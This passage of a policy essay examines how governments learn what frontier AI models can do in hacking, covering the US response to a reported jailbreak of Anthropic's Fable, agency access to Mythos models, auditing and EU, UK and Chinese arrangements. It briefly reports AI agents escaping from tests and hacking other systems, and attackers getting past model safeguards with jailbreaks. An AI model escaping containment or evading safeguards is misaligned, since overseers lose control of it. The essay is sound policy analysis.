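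On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. His statement is too vague to show what they had tested.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. Anthropic's comparison names models that other people can test, Moussouris's reading of the paper supports the account, and the government has published no results that contradict it. There is much less public evidence on whether the release was safe, because nobody outside the government knows what its testers found.

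### What a tip from an investor or a rival is worth

Officials first heard of the bypass from Amazon, which had several interests in the matter. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing, so it stood to lose money if Fable failed. It also sells its own AI models and provides cloud services to governments.

An invented example shows how much a source's interests can matter. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 bypasses are serious. An investor that would lose money by raising the alarm reports 8 of the 10 serious bypasses and only 9 of the 90 trivial ones, so a bypass it reports has an 8 in 17, or 47 percent, chance of being serious. A rival that would gain from raising the alarm reports 9 of the serious bypasses and 54 of the trivial ones. A bypass it reports has a 9 in 63, or 14 percent, chance of being serious, which is only slightly higher than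 the 10 percent chance for any bypass.

Six reports from rivals would raise the chance to about 56 percent if each company had found its own bypass and decided independently whether to report it, but would leave it at 14 percent if all six were passing on the same discovery. Fox Business reports that Amazon and the five other companies had all been testing Fable and found a workaround, while Axios reports only that the other five called officials. Those five companies haven't been publicly named, so outsiders can't tell how much their calls should raise the chance.

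How Amazon came to raise the matter is also unclear. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else, that officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, and that he was worried about every developer's models. Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who says the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Neither version suggests that Amazon set out to get Fable banned. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Washington Post, whose report played down the role of Amazon's tip.

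A source's motives matter most when an agency is deciding whether to look into a tip. Amazon's report described a method that government testers could try themselves, and if it worked for them, it no longer mattered whether Amazon was an investor or a rival. But repeating the method shows only that it works. To judge whether the finding is serious, the testers have to compare the result with what attackers can already do, and a rival has little reason to include that comparison in its report.

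The government's response also affects who will report next time. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the controls could discourage developers from being open with officials, Nolan reports. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Both could be right, since a developer may well hand over its model on time and still say as little as possible about what the model can do.

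### Making claims checkable

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bracy that assessing the risks takes independent testing, not just companies' blog posts. Independent testers also need a way to compare their findings. In June there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so Amazon, Anthropic and the government could all honestly describe the same result differently.

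Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it unlocks.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

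By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It would presumably score higher on discoverability because the technique was simple. Anthropic designed the scale just after a dispute in which capability gain was its best argument, so agencies should check how much weight the scale gives that criterion. Still, a government tester could score each criterion separately and show where it disagreed with Anthropic.

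#### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts some legal force behind developers' claims. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires these large developers to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
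- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Lying therefore carries a penalty, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, but a company worth $965 billion could easily afford the fine. Protection for employees who report dangers may be more effective, because they know which results the company left out.

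The law covers much less hacking than its name suggests. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the law applies to models that act without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a foreign intelligence service quietly steal secrets might not meet that definition. Amazon's bypass of Fable probably wouldn't have been a reportable incident either, since nobody had reported harm from it. Because the law measures a model's size by the computing used to train it, a model trained with little computing could fall outside the law even if it were excellent at hacking.

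Incident reports go to a state emergency office, which can choose whether to pass them to the federal government. The law also leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer, so a developer can more easily avoid getting a bad result than hide one.

#### Auditors under the White House accord

Federal commitments on auditing are voluntary. President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

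An auditor with access to the records could compare what a company tells ministers with what its own tests found. This would partly solve the problem of silence in Dye's model, because the auditor could tell whether a company had tested for an ability and withheld the result or had never tested for it. Audits would be most useful for checking reassuring claims, such as that a model lacks an ability, because the developer can't prove these by demonstration.

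The value of an audit depends largely on what the auditors check. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor could start work before knowing what standard to apply. A check on internal controls can also confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without showing that the procedure was any good. And a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too critical, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar problem because they depend on the companies for access.

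#### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require much of what developers now do voluntarily. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

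Mandatory assessment would make it harder for a developer to stay silent by saying it had never tested, and outside testing would give agencies results that didn't come from the company selling the model. But a power to block training would give developers a much stronger motive to understate what their models can do, because an alarming result could mean losing months of work. The government would therefore need good independent tests before it could use that power sensibly.

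Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His worry has some basis, because a company with thousands of staff can pay for evaluators and assessments more easily than a start-up can. He had helped to keep the June order voluntary for the same reason, although he defended the compulsory controls on Anthropic less than two weeks later. As a venture capitalist, he also works in an industry that profits when start-ups face lighter rules, so his objection deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's proposal.

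Whether the plan would protect Anthropic from competition depends mostly on which companies it covers. Testing rules that applied to every developer would burden small ones most. The waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and might give their rivals two or three months to catch up.

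## Who within a state knows

Honest disclosure by a developer informs only the officials who receive it. In April 2026, US agencies differed in how much they knew about what Claude Mythos Preview could do. NSA staff were using the model, while CISA, which helps to protect American banks and power plants, had only been briefed on it.

### Three tests of what a state knows

A state has no mind of its own, so what it knows has to come down to what its officials know and can act on. Three tests help to decide whether it knows what a model can do:

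- Evidence: someone in the government has good evidence, such as the records of a well-run test.
- Delivery: that evidence, or a reliable conclusion from it, reaches the people whose decisions or operations depend on it.
- Timing: it reaches them early enough to use.

Not everyone would accept the delivery test. The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in *Social Knowing* (2010) that science can still know a published result that every living scientist has forgotten, because anyone who needs it can look it up. That is plausible for an open journal, but a secret report is stored in a system that most officials can't search, and they can't ask for a report they have never heard of.

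The attacks of September 11, 2001 show what can happen when information doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. Nobody put him on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack one of the planes. The FBI had a similar weakness and "lacked the ability to know what it knew", according to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004).

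The timing test is stricter than the everyday meaning of "know". A general who hears about a weakness the day after an attack knows about it, but too late to prevent the attack. Suppose a finding has to pass through three offices, and each takes ten days and forwards it 80 percent of the time. About half of the findings would arrive, and they would take 30 days, which is the full length of the early-access window in the June order.

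#### The analyst and the commander

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency has excellent evidence that a model can get through a firewall that protects a military base. The evidence comes from a test that relied on a secret source, so the agency classifies the result at a level the base's commander isn't cleared to see. The commander could replace the firewall within a day but has no evidence that it's vulnerable, so for the purpose of protecting the base, the state doesn't know about the weakness.

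Intelligence agencies have a partial remedy called a tear line, a version of a report with the most sensitive details removed so that more people can read it. The commander might receive an instruction to replace the firewall by Friday, with no explanation. That would satisfy the delivery test if the commander trusted it, but a busy commander could easily put off an order that came without reasons.

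Delivery depends on whether the finding reaches someone with the authority to act on it. The commander may not need to know if someone else can order the replacement. A secret known to only five people can meet this test if one of them has that authority.

#### The agency that scans only its own networks

Suppose an agency has had a model for months and uses it only to look for weaknesses in its own networks. The model finds 300 flaws, and the agency fixes them all. The findings reach the right people in time because the staff who ran the scan also install the patches.

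The agency has good evidence only on whether the model can find flaws in the agency's own software. It doesn't know how many flaws the model missed, whether the model could have turned any of the 300 flaws it found into a working exploit, or whether it could have moved between machines without setting off an alarm. If a minister asked whether the model could break into a foreign ministry, the agency would be guessing. Someone who had only read the AI Security Institute's published results could probably give a better answer.

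Axios reported in April that organisations with Mythos Preview were mostly using it to scan their own systems. A list of the agencies that have a model is therefore a poor guide to which of them know its offensive capability.

### Which American agencies had Mythos

Access to Anthropic's two Mythos models differed a good deal between parts of the US government:

| Body | In April 2026 | By late June |
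|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview | Parts of the agency had lost Mythos 5 |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing Mythos Preview | Had apparently tested Anthropic's newest model |
| CISA | Briefing only | Full access to Mythos Preview |
| Federal technology chiefs | Waiting to hear whether they could use it | Briefed by Anthropic in May |

Around the launch, an Anthropic official said the company had briefed "a broader array of actors" beyond CISA and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official wouldn't say whether those actors included the Pentagon.

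The government did fairly well at getting evidence, since the NSA and CAISI both had the model within weeks of its announcement, but it did worse at getting that evidence to defenders. Axios reported that CISA had no access to the model, and pointed out that security teams at utilities and banks often look to the agency to tell them which threats to deal with first. CISA had only a description from the company that made the model, so it couldn't, for example, try the model on the control software that a water company uses.

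CISA's position had hardly improved by late May. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that its acting director, Nick Andersen, had joined early White House calls about the new models but had little influence on the response. The agency had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source said companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with, which also kept information from reaching the agency.

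It's hard to say how much damage the delay did. The software companies in Project Glasswing could issue patches without CISA's help, and some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. But a small water company with no security staff needs CISA to say which patch is urgent.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview about a week before June 17, some nine weeks after the announcement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. According to an inside source cited by CPO Magazine, a CISA team that tests other agencies' defences was using Mythos to scan government software and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. If so, CISA was learning where federal code was weak, which is part of its job, but probably learning less about what an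 attacker with the model could do to a power grid.

In October, CISA and the NSA led the publication of voluntary guidance on how developers should secure the closed environments in which they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). CISA was evidently involved in the discussion again by then. But joint guidance doesn't require the NSA to share its test results, so the guidance is only weak evidence that CISA knew what the NSA had found.

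#### The NSA's loss of Mythos 5

An agency can also lose access to a model it has started to rely on. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 because of export controls the Commerce Department imposed in June 2026. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites one person who said some analysts had been told they would lose it, and another who said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

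The Economist's defence editor relayed a less reassuring account from a US official, who said the NSA's red teams (authorised testers who attack a network to find its weaknesses) no longer had access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing. Both accounts could be right if different teams had different arrangements.

The analysts would have kept any results they already had, but they couldn't repeat a test, or try a better method on a task the model had failed, until the government lifted the restrictions. The accounts don't establish whether the officials who wrote the controls knew that the controls would interrupt the NSA's work. If the officials didn't know, the delivery test failed in an unusual way, because one department lacked a fact about the government's own operations.

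#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to stop using Anthropic's products during the same months. It designated the company a supply chain risk in March after Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. The judge also blocked the president's government-wide ban on the company and an order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which kept Anthropic out of military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's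 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The NSA used Mythos Preview despite the dispute. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency had obtained "carveouts" with the company. One of Axios's sources said in April that other parts of the department were also using the model, while the department's lawyers argued that Anthropic's tools were a threat to national security.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, didn't think the dispute had set back the intelligence agencies in the near term. But he warned that it would become a "massive liability" if it dragged on, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He was speaking in May, before the NSA lost Mythos 5, and only about the intelligence agencies.

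The dispute probably did more harm elsewhere in government, because officials who aren't sure they are allowed to use a model are unlikely to test it thoroughly. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that civilian agencies had to ask the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and that the office replied it was looking into the matter. The Treasury was negotiating for access at the time. An administration official argued that a department worried about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid had no stake in a dispute about weapons.

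The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's worry that a model with too many built-in restrictions might shut down during a military operation. But NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of a government order. An agency can reduce both risks by having models from several suppliers, and that month the White House told intelligence and defence agencies to do so.

#### What Anthropic told officials and Congress

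Federal agencies learned some of what they knew directly from Anthropic. The company briefed their chief information officers, who run each agency's computer systems, on May 7 and 8. It briefed the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*.

The NSA had been using the model since at least April and may have privately told the technology chiefs what it had found. If it didn't, they had to rely on Anthropic, which wanted the government as a customer. One administration official accused the company of using "fear tactics" and its "Mythos cyber weapon" to win friends in government. Anthropic could accurately describe what the model had done in the company's own tests, but not how it would perform against a particular agency's network.

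In June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. After The Economist repeated the remark, many people online took it to mean that AI was far more dangerous than they had thought. A US official told the magazine's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks.

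A journalist posted the correction on social media and attributed it to an unnamed official, so it isn't certain that Warner was wrong. Either way, a red team getting into most of the classified systems in hours would be alarming, even in an exercise. Warner's sentence doesn't explain how the test worked. The result would mean much less if the team had started inside the networks with valid passwords, or if the defenders had orders not to respond. Warner is one of the best-placed overseers in Congress and had heard the finding from the head of the NSA, but the public still couldn't tell what the model had done.

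### The fight over who should evaluate models

Congress and the agencies might have had a more reliable source if one body had clearly been in charge of testing. In May 2026 the administration was divided over who that should be, a dispute that people involved called a "knife fight", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies. The Commerce Department, where CAISI already tested models, objected. A third group of officials wanted little testing by anyone because they thought it would slow American companies down.

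Supporters of the intelligence agencies argued that a model that can find and exploit flaws on its own is a national security matter, which a civilian standards body shouldn't judge. The agencies also have the deepest expertise in hacking. Himes said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

Commerce officials replied that testing depends on companies handing over their models voluntarily, and that companies would be less willing to give them to spies. They also thought other countries would see the tests as preparation for using the models as weapons. CAISI already had agreements with developers and had tested their models.

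The warning about companies looks overstated for Anthropic, which let the NSA use Mythos Preview while suing the NSA's parent department, and reportedly sent engineers to help. A smaller developer with many foreign customers might be more reluctant. The warning about other countries is harder to dismiss, because the NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought the intelligence agencies should help assess models but shouldn't be in charge of the assessments. Developers also worry that models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which are outside the NSA's field, and no single agency has all the expertise that a full assessment needs.

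The struggle became public when CAISI put up a web page announcing its three new agreements with developers, then took it down a few days later. Its staff were told to remove the page but not why. Uren cites a Washington Post report that the reason was "sensitivity" at the White House. Later in May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the administration seemed to prefer having intelligence agencies take the lead.

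#### How the June order settled it

The White House order of June 2 gave the most important decision to the intelligence side. The NSA's director determines which models count as covered frontier models. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is among the bodies consulted on test design, but the order doesn't name it among those the director must consult about a particular model.

The victory was partial. The order doesn't create the proposed centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and it leaves CAISI's agreements with developers in place. Its classified tests cover only hacking, so the NSA doesn't take on the biological and chemical work that Uren thought it was badly suited to do.

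The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with industry, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to check reported software flaws and decide which to fix first. It told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could learn from the clearinghouse which patch to install this week, but not what the newest model could do to its network, which it would need to know to decide whether to replace the whole system.

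Formal authority mattered less than personal influence. Transformer describes the June export controls as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it, but according to Transformer the tests had little effect on the outcome.

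If that is right, evidence reached the department that issued the order but didn't influence the order. The delivery test as stated may therefore be too easy to pass. A report can reach the right official on time and still have less influence than a phone call from someone the minister trusts more. The same could happen to the intelligence agencies' results.

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in October the president chose the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the spy agencies, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. The director thus gained a leading role in AI policy after all, though by leading a task force rather than a testing centre.

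The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that research centres the government funds but doesn't run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The plan would add time to a process that has only 30 days for early access. The centres also work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of Anthropic.

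### Britain's shorter route

Britain has less of this rivalry, because one institute, AISI, does most of the testing and is well connected to the rest of the government. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

AISI also works with the NCSC, which reviewed the design of the Zero Energy range. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. In the United States, CAISI's access did not extend to CISA, which needed its own arrangement and did not get the model until June.

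Britain has detailed results from an institute that tests models with their safeguards off. Those results also pass through few people before reaching someone who can act on them. An adviser who works at AISI can tell the prime minister that a new model has completed every cyber range, and explain what the ranges don't test. Warner had no such help when he repeated the NSA director's remark.

Still, appointments and partnerships show that these organisations have a way to share information, but not what they share. A former GCHQ official knows whom to call, but may no longer have access to the agency's secrets. Stronger evidence would be a particular AISI result that led the NCSC to change its advice or the National Cyber Force to change a plan, though the change of plan would almost certainly be secret.

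Britain depends most on others for how soon it learns of new findings. It learned of the weaknesses in widely used cryptography only when the Americans chose to tell it. Close allies share at least some conclusions. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months. The warning doesn't show whether all five had tested the models or some were relying on the others' results.

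### European states without a frontier developer

Most European Union countries have neither a leading developer at home nor a place in the Five Eyes. Their agencies can buy models on general sale, but Anthropic never released Mythos Preview that way.

Project Glasswing added about 150 partners in early June, including companies in power, water and healthcare, and Defense One reports that it covers more than 15 countries. A foreign government doesn't necessarily learn anything from having a partner in its country. If a European grid operator had the model, the country's cyber agency would learn from it only what the operator chose to share, and the operator would mostly have scanned its own network.

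Access through an American company is also easy to lose. When the US government began to relax the June export controls, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A European agency that lost access in the middle of a test could have done nothing to restore it, and even the NSA had trouble keeping its access.

#### The European Commission's powers

The EU has a legal power that neither AISI nor the NSA has under the June order. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

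Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents aren't enough to show that it is following the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Developers can legally turn down CAISI, but refusing the Commission would put their European sales at risk.

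The Commission's power to test models will produce evidence only if it finds evaluators who can use it. Its first cases may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. An investigation into the escapes could produce good evidence of what the agents can do, because the records show which systems they broke into and how.

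Some lawyers argue that the Commission can't investigate this, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission can't see what happens in the months when a developer learns most about its model. The Act does require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a computing threshold. The Commission may learn early from this notice that a powerful model is coming, but not what the model can do.

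The EU's biggest difficulty may be getting results to the agencies that need them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the agencies that defend networks or break into them are national, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and France's foreign intelligence service. The Commission would hold its results as a regulator with a duty to protect companies' secrets. It could work out a way to share a serious finding, but unlike AISI, it isn't part of the same government as those agencies.

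### China and the value of control

China's government might know its developers' models better than the US government knows those of American developers, because it has much more power over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would find it very hard to refuse the access that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

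China already collects one kind of hacking knowledge from companies. Under rules from 2021, companies that make network products must report vulnerabilities in them to the industry ministry within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, that these reports also reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A Chinese developer would have to report a flaw that its model found in the developer's own product, but it is less clear whether the rule covers flaws the model found in someone else's software.

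Since 2023 China has required a security assessment for public AI services that could influence opinion. These assessments are of limited use to a cyber agency because they deal mainly with what a model says, such as whether it produces banned political content. Regulators can therefore examine a model closely before its release and still not know whether it can write an exploit.

Chinese agencies' legal power to demand information doesn't show what they have learned. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. That is an accusation by a rival government, and support could mean many things besides sharing test results. Public evidence would have to be more specific to show that Chinese agencies understand the hacking ability of Chinese models better than American agencies understand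 that of American models.

Even a ministry that controls a company can't obtain test results if the company has never seriously tested its model for hacking. A company that fears trouble with the authorities also has a reason not to test, or to play down an alarming result. A Chinese agency could instead take the model and test it itself, but only if it had good evaluators. Its advantage over the NSA would then be earlier and more certain access to the model.

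China's agencies can also learn about American models. The Chinese state group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign, so its members knew from experience what the model could do against real targets. According to a Google report described by Uren, state-backed and criminal groups now get anonymous, large-scale access to the best commercial models by automatically opening new accounts and using up free trials. They get the version with safeguards, unless they have a jailbreak, and they can't get models that a company hasn't released.

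#### What open weights let every state learn

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which removes much of any advantage their own government has. From the day of release, an agency in Washington, Paris or Nairobi can download the model and run it on a classified network. It can train away the safeguards and connect its own hacking tools, and the developer never sees the agency's queries. This is better access than most governments have to any American frontier model.

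What they learn lags the frontier by a few months. An agency with only GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, could have estimated fairly well what Anthropic's customers could do in the winter, but would have learned little about Mythos Preview.

An open model is a much better guide to what ordinary attackers can do, because many of them use the same model. An agency can also learn a lot about elicitation from it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs that it had found with Mythos Preview and other models. According to Uren, Mozilla gave much of the credit to the software it had built around the models, which directed them and filtered out false reports. Mozilla had found an impressive number of complex bugs by using the same methods with the older Opus 4.6. An agency could develop such software with an open model and use it with a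 stronger one as soon as it got access.

Two states with the same model weights can know different things about the model, because their evaluators, tools and computing power differ. A country with only three evaluators may have a copy of Kimi K3 and know less about it than CAISI does. China's agencies could also question the engineers who trained the model and see the training records, which don't come with the weights.

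They could also have had the model for months before everyone else. That head start ends when the developer publishes the weights, so it would last much longer if Chinese companies began keeping their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
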